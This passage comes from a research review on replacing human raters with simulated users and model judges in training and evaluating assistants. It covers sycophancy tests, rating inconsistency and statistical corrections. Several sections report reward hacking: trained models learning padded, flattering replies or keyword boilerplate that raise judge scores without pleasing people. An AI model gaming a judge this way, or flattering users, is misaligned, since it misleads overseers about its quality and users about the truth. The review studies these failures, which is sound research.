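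These correlations may be too optimistic for new users. GPT-4o extracted each profile from the same conversation that the simulation was then compared with. A tutoring profile recorded which concepts the student understood or struggled with, which depends partly on how well the assistant taught them. Some information about the assistant's performance may therefore have reached the simulator through the profile. A developer could still reuse the profiles to compare new assistants. Dou and colleagues did this with 18 models, but they report no human ratings of the new conversations. They tested simulators only for evaluation and leave training on the conversations to future work.

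### When the assistant disagrees

Users' reactions to an assistant that contradicts them may matter most for alignment. An assistant that people reward for agreeing can become sycophantic, and researchers use simulated users to test whether it gives in under pressure. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) looked for WildChat conversations in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed a belief of the user's, had models write the user's next message, and compared it with the real user's message.

 

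The table gives the share of next messages in which the user doubted, disputed or rejected what the assistant had said, or insisted on their own position.

| User | After a challenge | After an endorsement | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 |
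| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 |

Real users pushed back more than twice as often when the assistant had disagreed with them as when it had agreed. GPT-6 Luna, the main simulator in the study, pushed back equally often in both cases. Disagreement increased pushback from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 by roughly as much as it did for people, but both models pushed back far too often whether the assistant had disagreed or agreed. A simulator can therefore match people's overall rate of pushback without matching what triggers it, or the reverse. The Claude figures come from only 200 conversations, so the differences among those models are uncertain.

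Luna seemed to react mainly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a position, Luna pushed back 16% of the time if a model judge considered the position correct and 58% of the time if the judge considered it incorrect. Real users pushed back 7% and 12% of the time. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever really falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed with part of the argument. The real user repeated the claim, while Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong.

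This would be a serious flaw in a test for sycophancy. When an assistant agrees with a mistaken belief, a real user will usually keep believing it and may build on it in the next message. If the simulated user corrects the mistake instead, the test doesn't show how the assistant would respond to someone who still believes it. The problem resembles that of the judge that catches a wrong date most human raters miss, except that here the extra knowledge makes the simulator worse at its job however the developer intends to use it.

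The size of Luna's error depends on what counts as pushing back. After a challenge, 21% of its messages claimed that the assistant had misread the request, and about half of those checked actually insisted on the original point. Counting that half as pushback shrinks the gap between Luna and real users from 12 points to about 5, and counting all of these messages removes it. The study used models to label the conversations, with no human labels of its own. Its challenges and endorsements also came from different selections of conversations. The result about correctness is exploratory, although it held under every definition of pushback that Huang tried.

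Adding real users' replies to Luna's prompt as examples brought its overall rate of pushback closer to the human one, but didn't make it respond more to disagreement. Telling it to use only the knowledge the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, worked better. Its reactions to challenges and endorsements then differed about as much as real users' did, mostly because it corrected fewer of its own false claims. When the judge considered a challenge wrong, Luna disputed it about as often as before.

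### Implications for CAMEL-style users

Suh and colleagues did not test CAMEL's user agent, but it closely resembles their basic role-player. In both, a prompt determines the simulated user's behaviour, and no real person writes the opening message. CAMEL's agent is probably even less like a real user, because its prompt asks for one clear instruction after another, while the role-player was prompted to be vague and make mistakes. Anyone who trains a conversational assistant by reinforcement learning with a CAMEL-style user should therefore expect high training scores and check whether people notice any difference.

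The 50.6% result is less relevant to CAMEL's original use, in which Li and colleagues fine-tuned small models to imitate stored answers from gpt-3.5-turbo. A weak model can learn a lot from a stronger model's answers even if nobody would have phrased the questions that way. Realism also matters little when the second model isn't simulating a person. If its purpose is to break a programming task into steps for the first model, clear and complete instructions are an advantage.

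On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements in creative writing, and 10.2 points more in editing, than the one trained with the basic role-player. But the differences in maths and coding were not statistically significant. Suh and colleagues suggest that success on these tasks depends mostly on whether the assistant can solve the problem, which training with a more realistic user does little to change.

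Neither trained assistant improved significantly over the untrained one in numerical accuracy or code correctness. The choice of simulated user may have made no difference here because training with either one didn't teach these skills, so the result doesn't show that role-players are good enough for teaching maths and coding.

The exception also doesn't extend to tutoring, where the assistant has to respond to a student's misunderstanding as well as know the answer. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested simulators on about 2,000 real online maths lessons with middle-school students. Fine-tuned models matched students better than prompted ones in most respects, including how they wrote and whether they answered, asked a question or went off topic. Prompted models were slightly better at matching whether students' answers were correct, but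 mainly because they nearly always answered correctly, as students usually did.

Neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably reproduced students' mistakes. Where a real student had made an error, the prompted models made the same one at most 3% of the time and the best fine-tuned model 8%. GPT-4.1 reached only 19% even when given a summary of how that student had behaved in the lesson. The simulated students also responded in similar ways, while some real students wrote at length and others seemed helpless throughout. A tutor trained with these simulated students would get little practice at working out what a particular student has misunderstood.

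## The argument for replacing human raters, premise by premise

Human labels are expensive, and as *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* points out, people struggle to evaluate the complex behaviour of systems that outperform them. The argument for using a model judge instead has four premises:

1. Human ratings express preferences worth learning.
2. A good model judge tracks those preferences rather than a taste of its own.
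3. Where the judge is less accurate than people, a larger number of labels makes up for it.
4. The judge's verdicts stay accurate while another model trains to win them.

If all four hold, a developer can replace the human raters, pay much less and still get an assistant that people like as much.

The conclusion also has direct support that doesn't depend on the premises. In Google's RLAIF experiments, people liked assistants trained on AI labels about as much as assistants trained on human labels. This doesn't settle the matter, because *RLTHF* later found a gap between the two on dialogue, and each result comes from particular judges, datasets and amounts of training. Examining the premises helps predict where AI labels will work as well as human ones.

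### Human ratings express preferences worth learning

Researchers generally accept that ratings are imperfect. In their survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues call human feedback noisy, subjective and heterogeneous, but treat it as evidence of an underlying preference. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions whether such a preference always exists.

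The argument draws on sixty years of research into surveys and decisions. In 1964, Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. People without an opinion may answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Others form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind, which is why "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate" lead to different choices.

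Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in two datasets. In PRISM, they found 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges that the same person had scored twice on a 100-point scale. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, at 10, 50 and 100.

In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, ratings differed by at least 15 points in 36% of comparisons between similar requests. That figure overstates how inconsistent the raters were, because in four of the seven pairs of requests, the meanings differed enough that one request should have scored higher. For the three pairs with the same meaning, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems, then gave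 zero to a rephrased version.

The researchers then classified 44 cases from PRISM in which the same person had given identical exchanges very different scores. They attributed 25 to the absence of any real preference, as with the greeting, and 14 to preferences formed on the spot. In one of the 14, a person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. All 44 cases were chosen for their inconsistency, so these proportions don't mean that most ratings reflect no real preference.

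In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters scored requests 13 points less harmful on average than the other half did, so inconsistency isn't only random noise that would average out over many raters. Leaving out the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Part of this may come from the scale, because somebody who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves, and strict raters will therefore tend to look consistent. The result doesn't show that the lenient raters lacked opinions, and Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether leaving them out would improve a reward model.

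A defender of human ratings can reply that most preference labels are comparisons, which are easier than scores. A person who can't decide what score to give a greeting may still choose it over a rude reply every time. Ghafouri and colleagues largely accept this. They think comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably reflect stable preferences, and that somebody who chooses answer A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that may be worth learning. Their doubts apply most to contested judgements, such as whether an answer is politically neutral, harmful or emotionally supportive. Carelessness doesn't fully explain the inconsistencies in those judgements, because they persisted among people who passed attention checks.

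Unreliable ratings weaken the case for paying people without strengthening the case for a simulated rater. A judge that always scores the greeting at 80 is more consistent than the person, but it supplies a definite opinion where the person had none, and a reward model is then trained on that score as if it were a real preference. Raters may also disagree because they interpret the instructions differently. One may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative, and another to mean emotionally supportive. Replacing both with a judge similarly removes the disagreement without anybody having decided which meaning was right.

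Some preferences are real but not worth learning, and the usual example is a preference for flattery. If raters reward answers that agree with them, a model trained on their choices will learn to agree. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this idea on three sets of human comparisons. Anthropic's data came from crowdworkers acting as users, Chatbot Arena's from visitors to a public website, and Community Alignment's from annotators in five countries. A model graded how far each answer validated the user's claims, on a scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement.

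| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap (points) | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's data | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Where they differed, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. The preference was often strongest when the user was right, so agreeing was correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data only weakly support the claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

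The exception is serious, though, because Chatbot Arena users favoured the more validating answer by 23 points when they made a moral or interpersonal claim that the grader considered invalid. A reward model might also learn from justified agreement that agreement in general earns a high score, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out. Still, the differences between datasets suggest that the choice of raters and instructions matters a lot. A developer worried about flattery can choose different raters, change the instructions or rebalance the data without replacing people with language models.

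The study itself depends on a simulated rater, Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It matched the human majority on 92% of 299 test items when given the study's grading prompt. Two other graders found gaps in the same direction.

### A model's judgement tracks people's, not its own taste

A model judge can agree with people on one dataset because it has learned what they want, or because its own preferences happen to match theirs. These explanations predict different results on a new task. Three papers from 2026 give reasons to expect that models have their own preferences.

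Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested how well models predict what people do. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts of hundreds of behavioural experiments, with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. In one experiment, people pressed a key to say whether strings such as "seaplane" and "westscheme" were real words. The researchers measured the probability a model assigned to each participant's response.

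They compared base models, which have only had pre-training, with versions trained further to follow instructions, reason or process images. The further training made the predictions worse in almost every comparison. The average loss was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-following models and 0.14 for reasoning models. These effects are small but seem to be growing. Among the instruction-following versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, the loss rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

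Further training does more than make models overconfident. Binz and colleagues found that the trained models picked the most common human response less often than their base models did, which overconfidence alone would not cause. Adding a participant's age, nationality, education and similar information didn't help either, changing the predictions by at most 0.02 standard deviations in either direction.

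In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation. RLHF with a penalty for moving away from the starting model has a known ideal result:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$, $r(y)$ is the answer's reward, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose half of all people answer a question briefly and half at length, and the starting model does the same. If raters prefer the long answer 80% of the time, its reward is 1.39 higher. With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the odds of a long answer by four, so the model writes one 80% of the time. With a weaker penalty, $\beta = 0.5$, it does so 94% of the time, which makes its answers more popular with raters but less like those of the people it learned from, only half of whom answer at length.

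Yuan and colleagues tested this with answers that people had written and voted on, from Reddit and StackExchange. They trained two older open models with more weight on popular answers and compared them with copies trained on the same answers with equal weights. In all four combinations of model and dataset, favouring popular answers lowered the probability the model gave other human answers. Favouring unpopular answers also lowered it, as did random weights in all 40 runs. The loss therefore came from weighting some answers more than others, not from anything specific to human preferences. AI-generated training text can't explain it either, because people had written every answer.

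But a rater only has to predict which answers people prefer, not behave as those people do. Favouring popular answers made the models better at telling preferred answers from rejected ones in new pairs. Both papers are therefore evidence against using an ordinary assistant as a simulated user, which has to respond as people do, but preference training could even help a simulated rater.

The remedies also concern behaviour. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on an earlier collection of psychology experiments, predicted people's behaviour better by 0.28 standard deviations on experiments outside its training data. Yuan and colleagues made their models' answers harder to tell apart from human ones by training the models on human answers, which worked better than describing a typical Reddit user in the prompt.

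In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested models as judges. They collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu, and ranked the answers to each question by votes. They then had models rank a test set of 3,600 of these answers, four per question at different levels of popularity.

The language models did little better than chance. Their average rank correlation with the votes was −0.127 for ChatGPT, −0.080 for DeepSeek, −0.004 for Llama and 0.182 for Claude, where 0 means no relationship. A simple predictor that used a numerical representation of the text reached 0.214. Another, based on scores for an answer's logic, emotional appeal and expression, reached 0.359, so the text contained information about the votes that the language models failed to use or misinterpreted.

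The models' own writing suggests what they get wrong about popularity. When Zhang and colleagues asked them for more popular answers, they added claims, evidence and step-by-step justification. Answers that were actually popular stood out more for emotion and memorable expression, and explicit reasoning was weakly associated with fewer votes. A predictor trained on the models' version of popularity correlated at −0.073 with real popularity.

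But votes are a questionable standard, because an answer may collect them for being funny or appearing early. Zhang and colleagues showed 100 annotators an AI-written answer beside a real one. The annotators preferred the AI-written answer in 60.4% of comparisons, although they thought the real one looked more human in 93.3%. The researchers caution that asking both questions together may have influenced the annotators' responses. Even so, people who compare two answers side by side seem to have preferences closer to the models' than people who vote while browsing do.

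The study also lacks a human baseline, because no paid raters ranked the same 3,600 answers. They might have predicted the votes just as badly. The study does show that "what people prefer" can refer to different things. Validating a judge against paid raters provides evidence that it can predict paid raters' preferences, but a developer who wants to know what users will respond to needs separate evidence.

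### More labels make up for worse ones

Extra labels reduce random error, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out, but they don't reduce bias, which is error in a consistent direction.

Suppose people prefer answers in a certain style 50% of the time, but a simulator chooses them 60% of the time. With 100 simulated labels, the estimate has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points, so a careful reader would suspect that the true figure could be 50%. With 100,000 labels, the standard error falls to 0.15 points, but the estimate is still about 60%. The extra labels make the estimate look more precise without removing the 10-point error. An estimate from just 25 human labels would have a standard error of 10 points, so it would typically be about as far off as one from an unlimited number of simulated labels.

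The same bias affects training. A reward model that fits the simulated labels gives the style an advantage of 0.41, although people are indifferent to it. Reinforcement learning will then make the style more common, and adding more simulated labels only makes the wrong estimate more precise.

A small number of human labels can remove the bias from an average. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, explain how it works for model judges. The simulator labels everything, people label a random sample of $m$ items that the simulator has labelled too, and the estimate is

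$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{S} + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(H_j - S_j)$$

Here $\bar{S}$ is the simulated average over the large set, and $H_j$ and $S_j$ are the human and simulated labels for item $j$ of the sample, with 1 for a preference for the style and 0 otherwise. Suppose 60% of the simulated labels over the large set are preferences for the style. On 500 sampled items, the share is 61% for simulated labels and 51% for human labels. The average difference is −10 points, so the corrected estimate is 50%.

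The correction removes the bias whatever the quality of the simulator, but the precision of the result depends on how often the simulator and people agree. The table shows standard errors for this example in percentage points, calculated with formulas from Chen and colleagues. It assumes 500 human labels and enough simulated labels to make their random error negligible.

| Method | Simulator agrees with people 90% of the time | Simulator agrees 65% of the time |
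|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Correction with the average difference | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Weighted correction | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Correction from the judge's estimated error rates | 1.6 | 7.0 |

At 65% agreement, the ordinary correction gives a worse estimate than ignoring the simulator. The correction averages the differences between the person's and the simulator's labels, which are 0 when the two agree and 1 or −1 when they don't. At 90% agreement, nearly all the differences are 0, so their average varies less from sample to sample than the average of 500 human labels. At 65%, more than a third are 1 or −1, and their average varies more. In this example, the correction starts to help once agreement passes 74%. It probably would not have helped with AlpacaFarm's pool, which matched the human majority 65% of the time.

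The weighted version, known as PPI++, avoids this problem. It starts from the human average and adds only a fraction of the information from the simulator:

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \bar{H} + \lambda\,(\bar{S} - \bar{S}_m)$$

$\bar{H}$ and $\bar{S}_m$ are the human and simulated averages on the sample that people labelled. Setting the weight $\lambda$ to 0 leaves out the simulator, and setting it to 1 gives the ordinary correction. The best weight in the example is 0.83 at 90% agreement and 0.31 at 65%. Chen and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no labels, no method can be more precise in large samples than the best-weighted correction without further assumptions.

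The weighted correction also lets us estimate how many human labels a simulator can replace. If the simulator agrees with people 90% of the time, 500 human labels and an unlimited number of simulated ones are as informative as 1,500 human labels. At 65% agreement, they are as informative as about 550, so the simulator replaces only about 50 human labels.

The last row of the table uses the human sample to estimate how often the judge is wrong in each direction, then works backwards from the simulated average. Chen and colleagues show that this older approach is less precise than the ordinary correction. At 65% agreement, it divides by 0.3, which multiplies every error in the estimates by more than three. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) also models the judge's error rates, but uses them in a statistical test of whether a model is good enough. It argues that this test makes the effect of choosing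 a particular judge explicit and keeps its error guarantees in small samples.

These methods require people to label a random sample, or at least one chosen without regard to earlier results. But evaluators often want to use earlier results to collect more votes on the models that are hardest to tell apart. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the correction to rankings in which earlier votes determine which models people compare next.

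Correcting an average, such as an estimated win rate, doesn't correct the simulator's labels for individual comparisons, and a reward model learns from those labels one by one. For training, a developer has to find and replace the wrong labels, which usually means sending selected items to people. *RLTHF* did this successfully with human labels for 6–7% of its data.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, ask whose judgements to buy when a simulator is more accurate for some people than for others. A small model, Qwen3-4B, predicts each person's choice from a profile. Three larger models make their own predictions, and their average serves as a guess at the truth. If the small model gives answer A a probability of $p$ and the larger models average $\mu$, the expected error of the small model's label is

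$$s = \mu(1-p)^2 + (1-\mu)p^2$$

When all the models put A at 0.9, $s$ is 0.09. When the small model puts A at 0.9 and the others average 0.4, $s$ is 0.49, and the comparison is a better candidate for human labelling. The method then gives extra weight to people whose preferences the current labels represent badly, and to any group the developer wants to prioritise. With human labels on 20% of comparisons, the method closed 75–86% of the gap between training on AI labels alone and training on correct labels for every comparison.

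However, the "human" labels in these training experiments were synthetic. The test shows that the method finds labels that differ from a known answer, but real people are less consistent, as the ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms showed. The method also tends to miss cases where all four models make the same confident mistake about somebody, because $s$ is then low and the comparison is unlikely to be sent to a person. Having people label a small random sample would at least show how common such mistakes are.

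Sending items to people also assumes that people label them better. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a set of reward models, found that this depends on the tools they have, and its best labels came from people and models together. On one of its two measures, labels from a model alone had an agreement rate of 75%, and labels from people without AI tools had a rate of 81%. Combining a model with human curation raised the rate to 87%, and adding examples retrieved for each item raised it to 93%. The other measure put the four methods in the same order, with people alone (76%) just behind the basic combination (77%). The annotators weren't experts in all the maths and coding problems, where a model with tools is most useful for checking facts.

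### The judge withstands the model it trains

Agreement tests use answers that nobody wrote to please the judge. But during training, a model generates huge numbers of answers and learns to favor those that score well, including those that score well by mistake. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) measured both the judge's scores and people's preferences before and after such training.

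A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to predict the next line in everyday conversations. A judge running on the same model compared each prediction with the line a person had written, and gave a combined score of up to 2 for how similar the two were in meaning and how much of the real line's information the prediction contained. Two annotators then read 100 conversations and chose between the model's line and the real one without knowing which was which.

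| Training | Judge's score after training | Wins against the real line |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.5% |
| Judge's score as reward | about 1.4 | 0% |
| Judge's score as reward, with reasoning first | about 1.8 | 0% |
| Imitating the real lines | – | 47.25% |
| Imitating the real lines, with reasoning first | – | 49.75% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training, while the model went from winning more than a third of its comparisons to winning none. It learned to write long, over-accommodating replies full of affirmations and irrelevant details. Having the model reason before it replied raised the judge's scores but made the model much worse at predicting what people really said. Reasoning did help when the goal was imitation.

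This is a small study with a weak judge, and its scoring rules encouraged the failure. Predictions were scored on whether they contained all the information in the real line, and adding more could not lower that score, so long replies were safe. Gandhi and colleagues also tried scoring style and intention, but dropped both because the judge agreed poorly with people about them. A stronger judge with a rule against padding might have worked for longer.

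Size alone is not enough, though. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run in which the model ended up producing only empty opening phrases. A 72-billion-parameter judge kept rewarding them even though it had the correct solution for comparison. In the experiments by Suh and colleagues, judge scores rose but people showed no clear preference, although the simulated user may have been more of a cause than the judges.

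A judge can also fail when only a prompt changes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports on a system that rewrote an agent's instructions to improve the agent's scores. The judge weighted certain keywords heavily, so the system made the agent open every explanation with a standard paragraph full of them, which raised the scores even though the paragraph added nothing.

The developers had tuned that judge on 15 examples until it matched human labels 80% of the time, but on the full set of 54 it matched only 51.9% of the time. If the 15 were among the 54, agreement on the rest was about 41%. Fifteen examples are too few to measure agreement well, and repeated tuning on them inflates the measured agreement, so the judge was probably never as accurate as it seemed.

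Well-meant criteria can also lead a model judge to favour flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched 3,602 values for 20 likely to have this effect, and their selection included empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They trained a small Llama model against judging instructions that either emphasised or played down each value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained with the emphasising instructions agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. The effect is modest, and the researchers picked the values to produce it. Values chosen at random moved the results in both directions, so this is a risk to test for when writing a judge's instructions rather than a general property of model judges.

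Defenders of model judges can rightly reply that reward models trained on human labels are also exploitable, as the early decline in AlpacaFarm showed. They can add that optimising against AI labels often does improve an assistant in people's judgement, as the RLAIF experiments showed. The premise therefore does not hold in general, but it can hold when training is limited and the model is penalised for moving too far from its starting point.

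In practice, it is hard to know when to stop training. A judge that supplied the training labels can't reveal a decline caused by its own errors, which was the trouble with AlpacaFarm's single GPT-4 prompt. People can detect the decline by judging the new model's answers, which judgements collected before training don't cover. The correction for bias has the same limit. If people and the judge differed by 10 points on the starting model's answers, that figure is a poor guide to the difference on answers written after thousands of steps of training to score well with the judge, so people have to label a fresh sample as training goes on.
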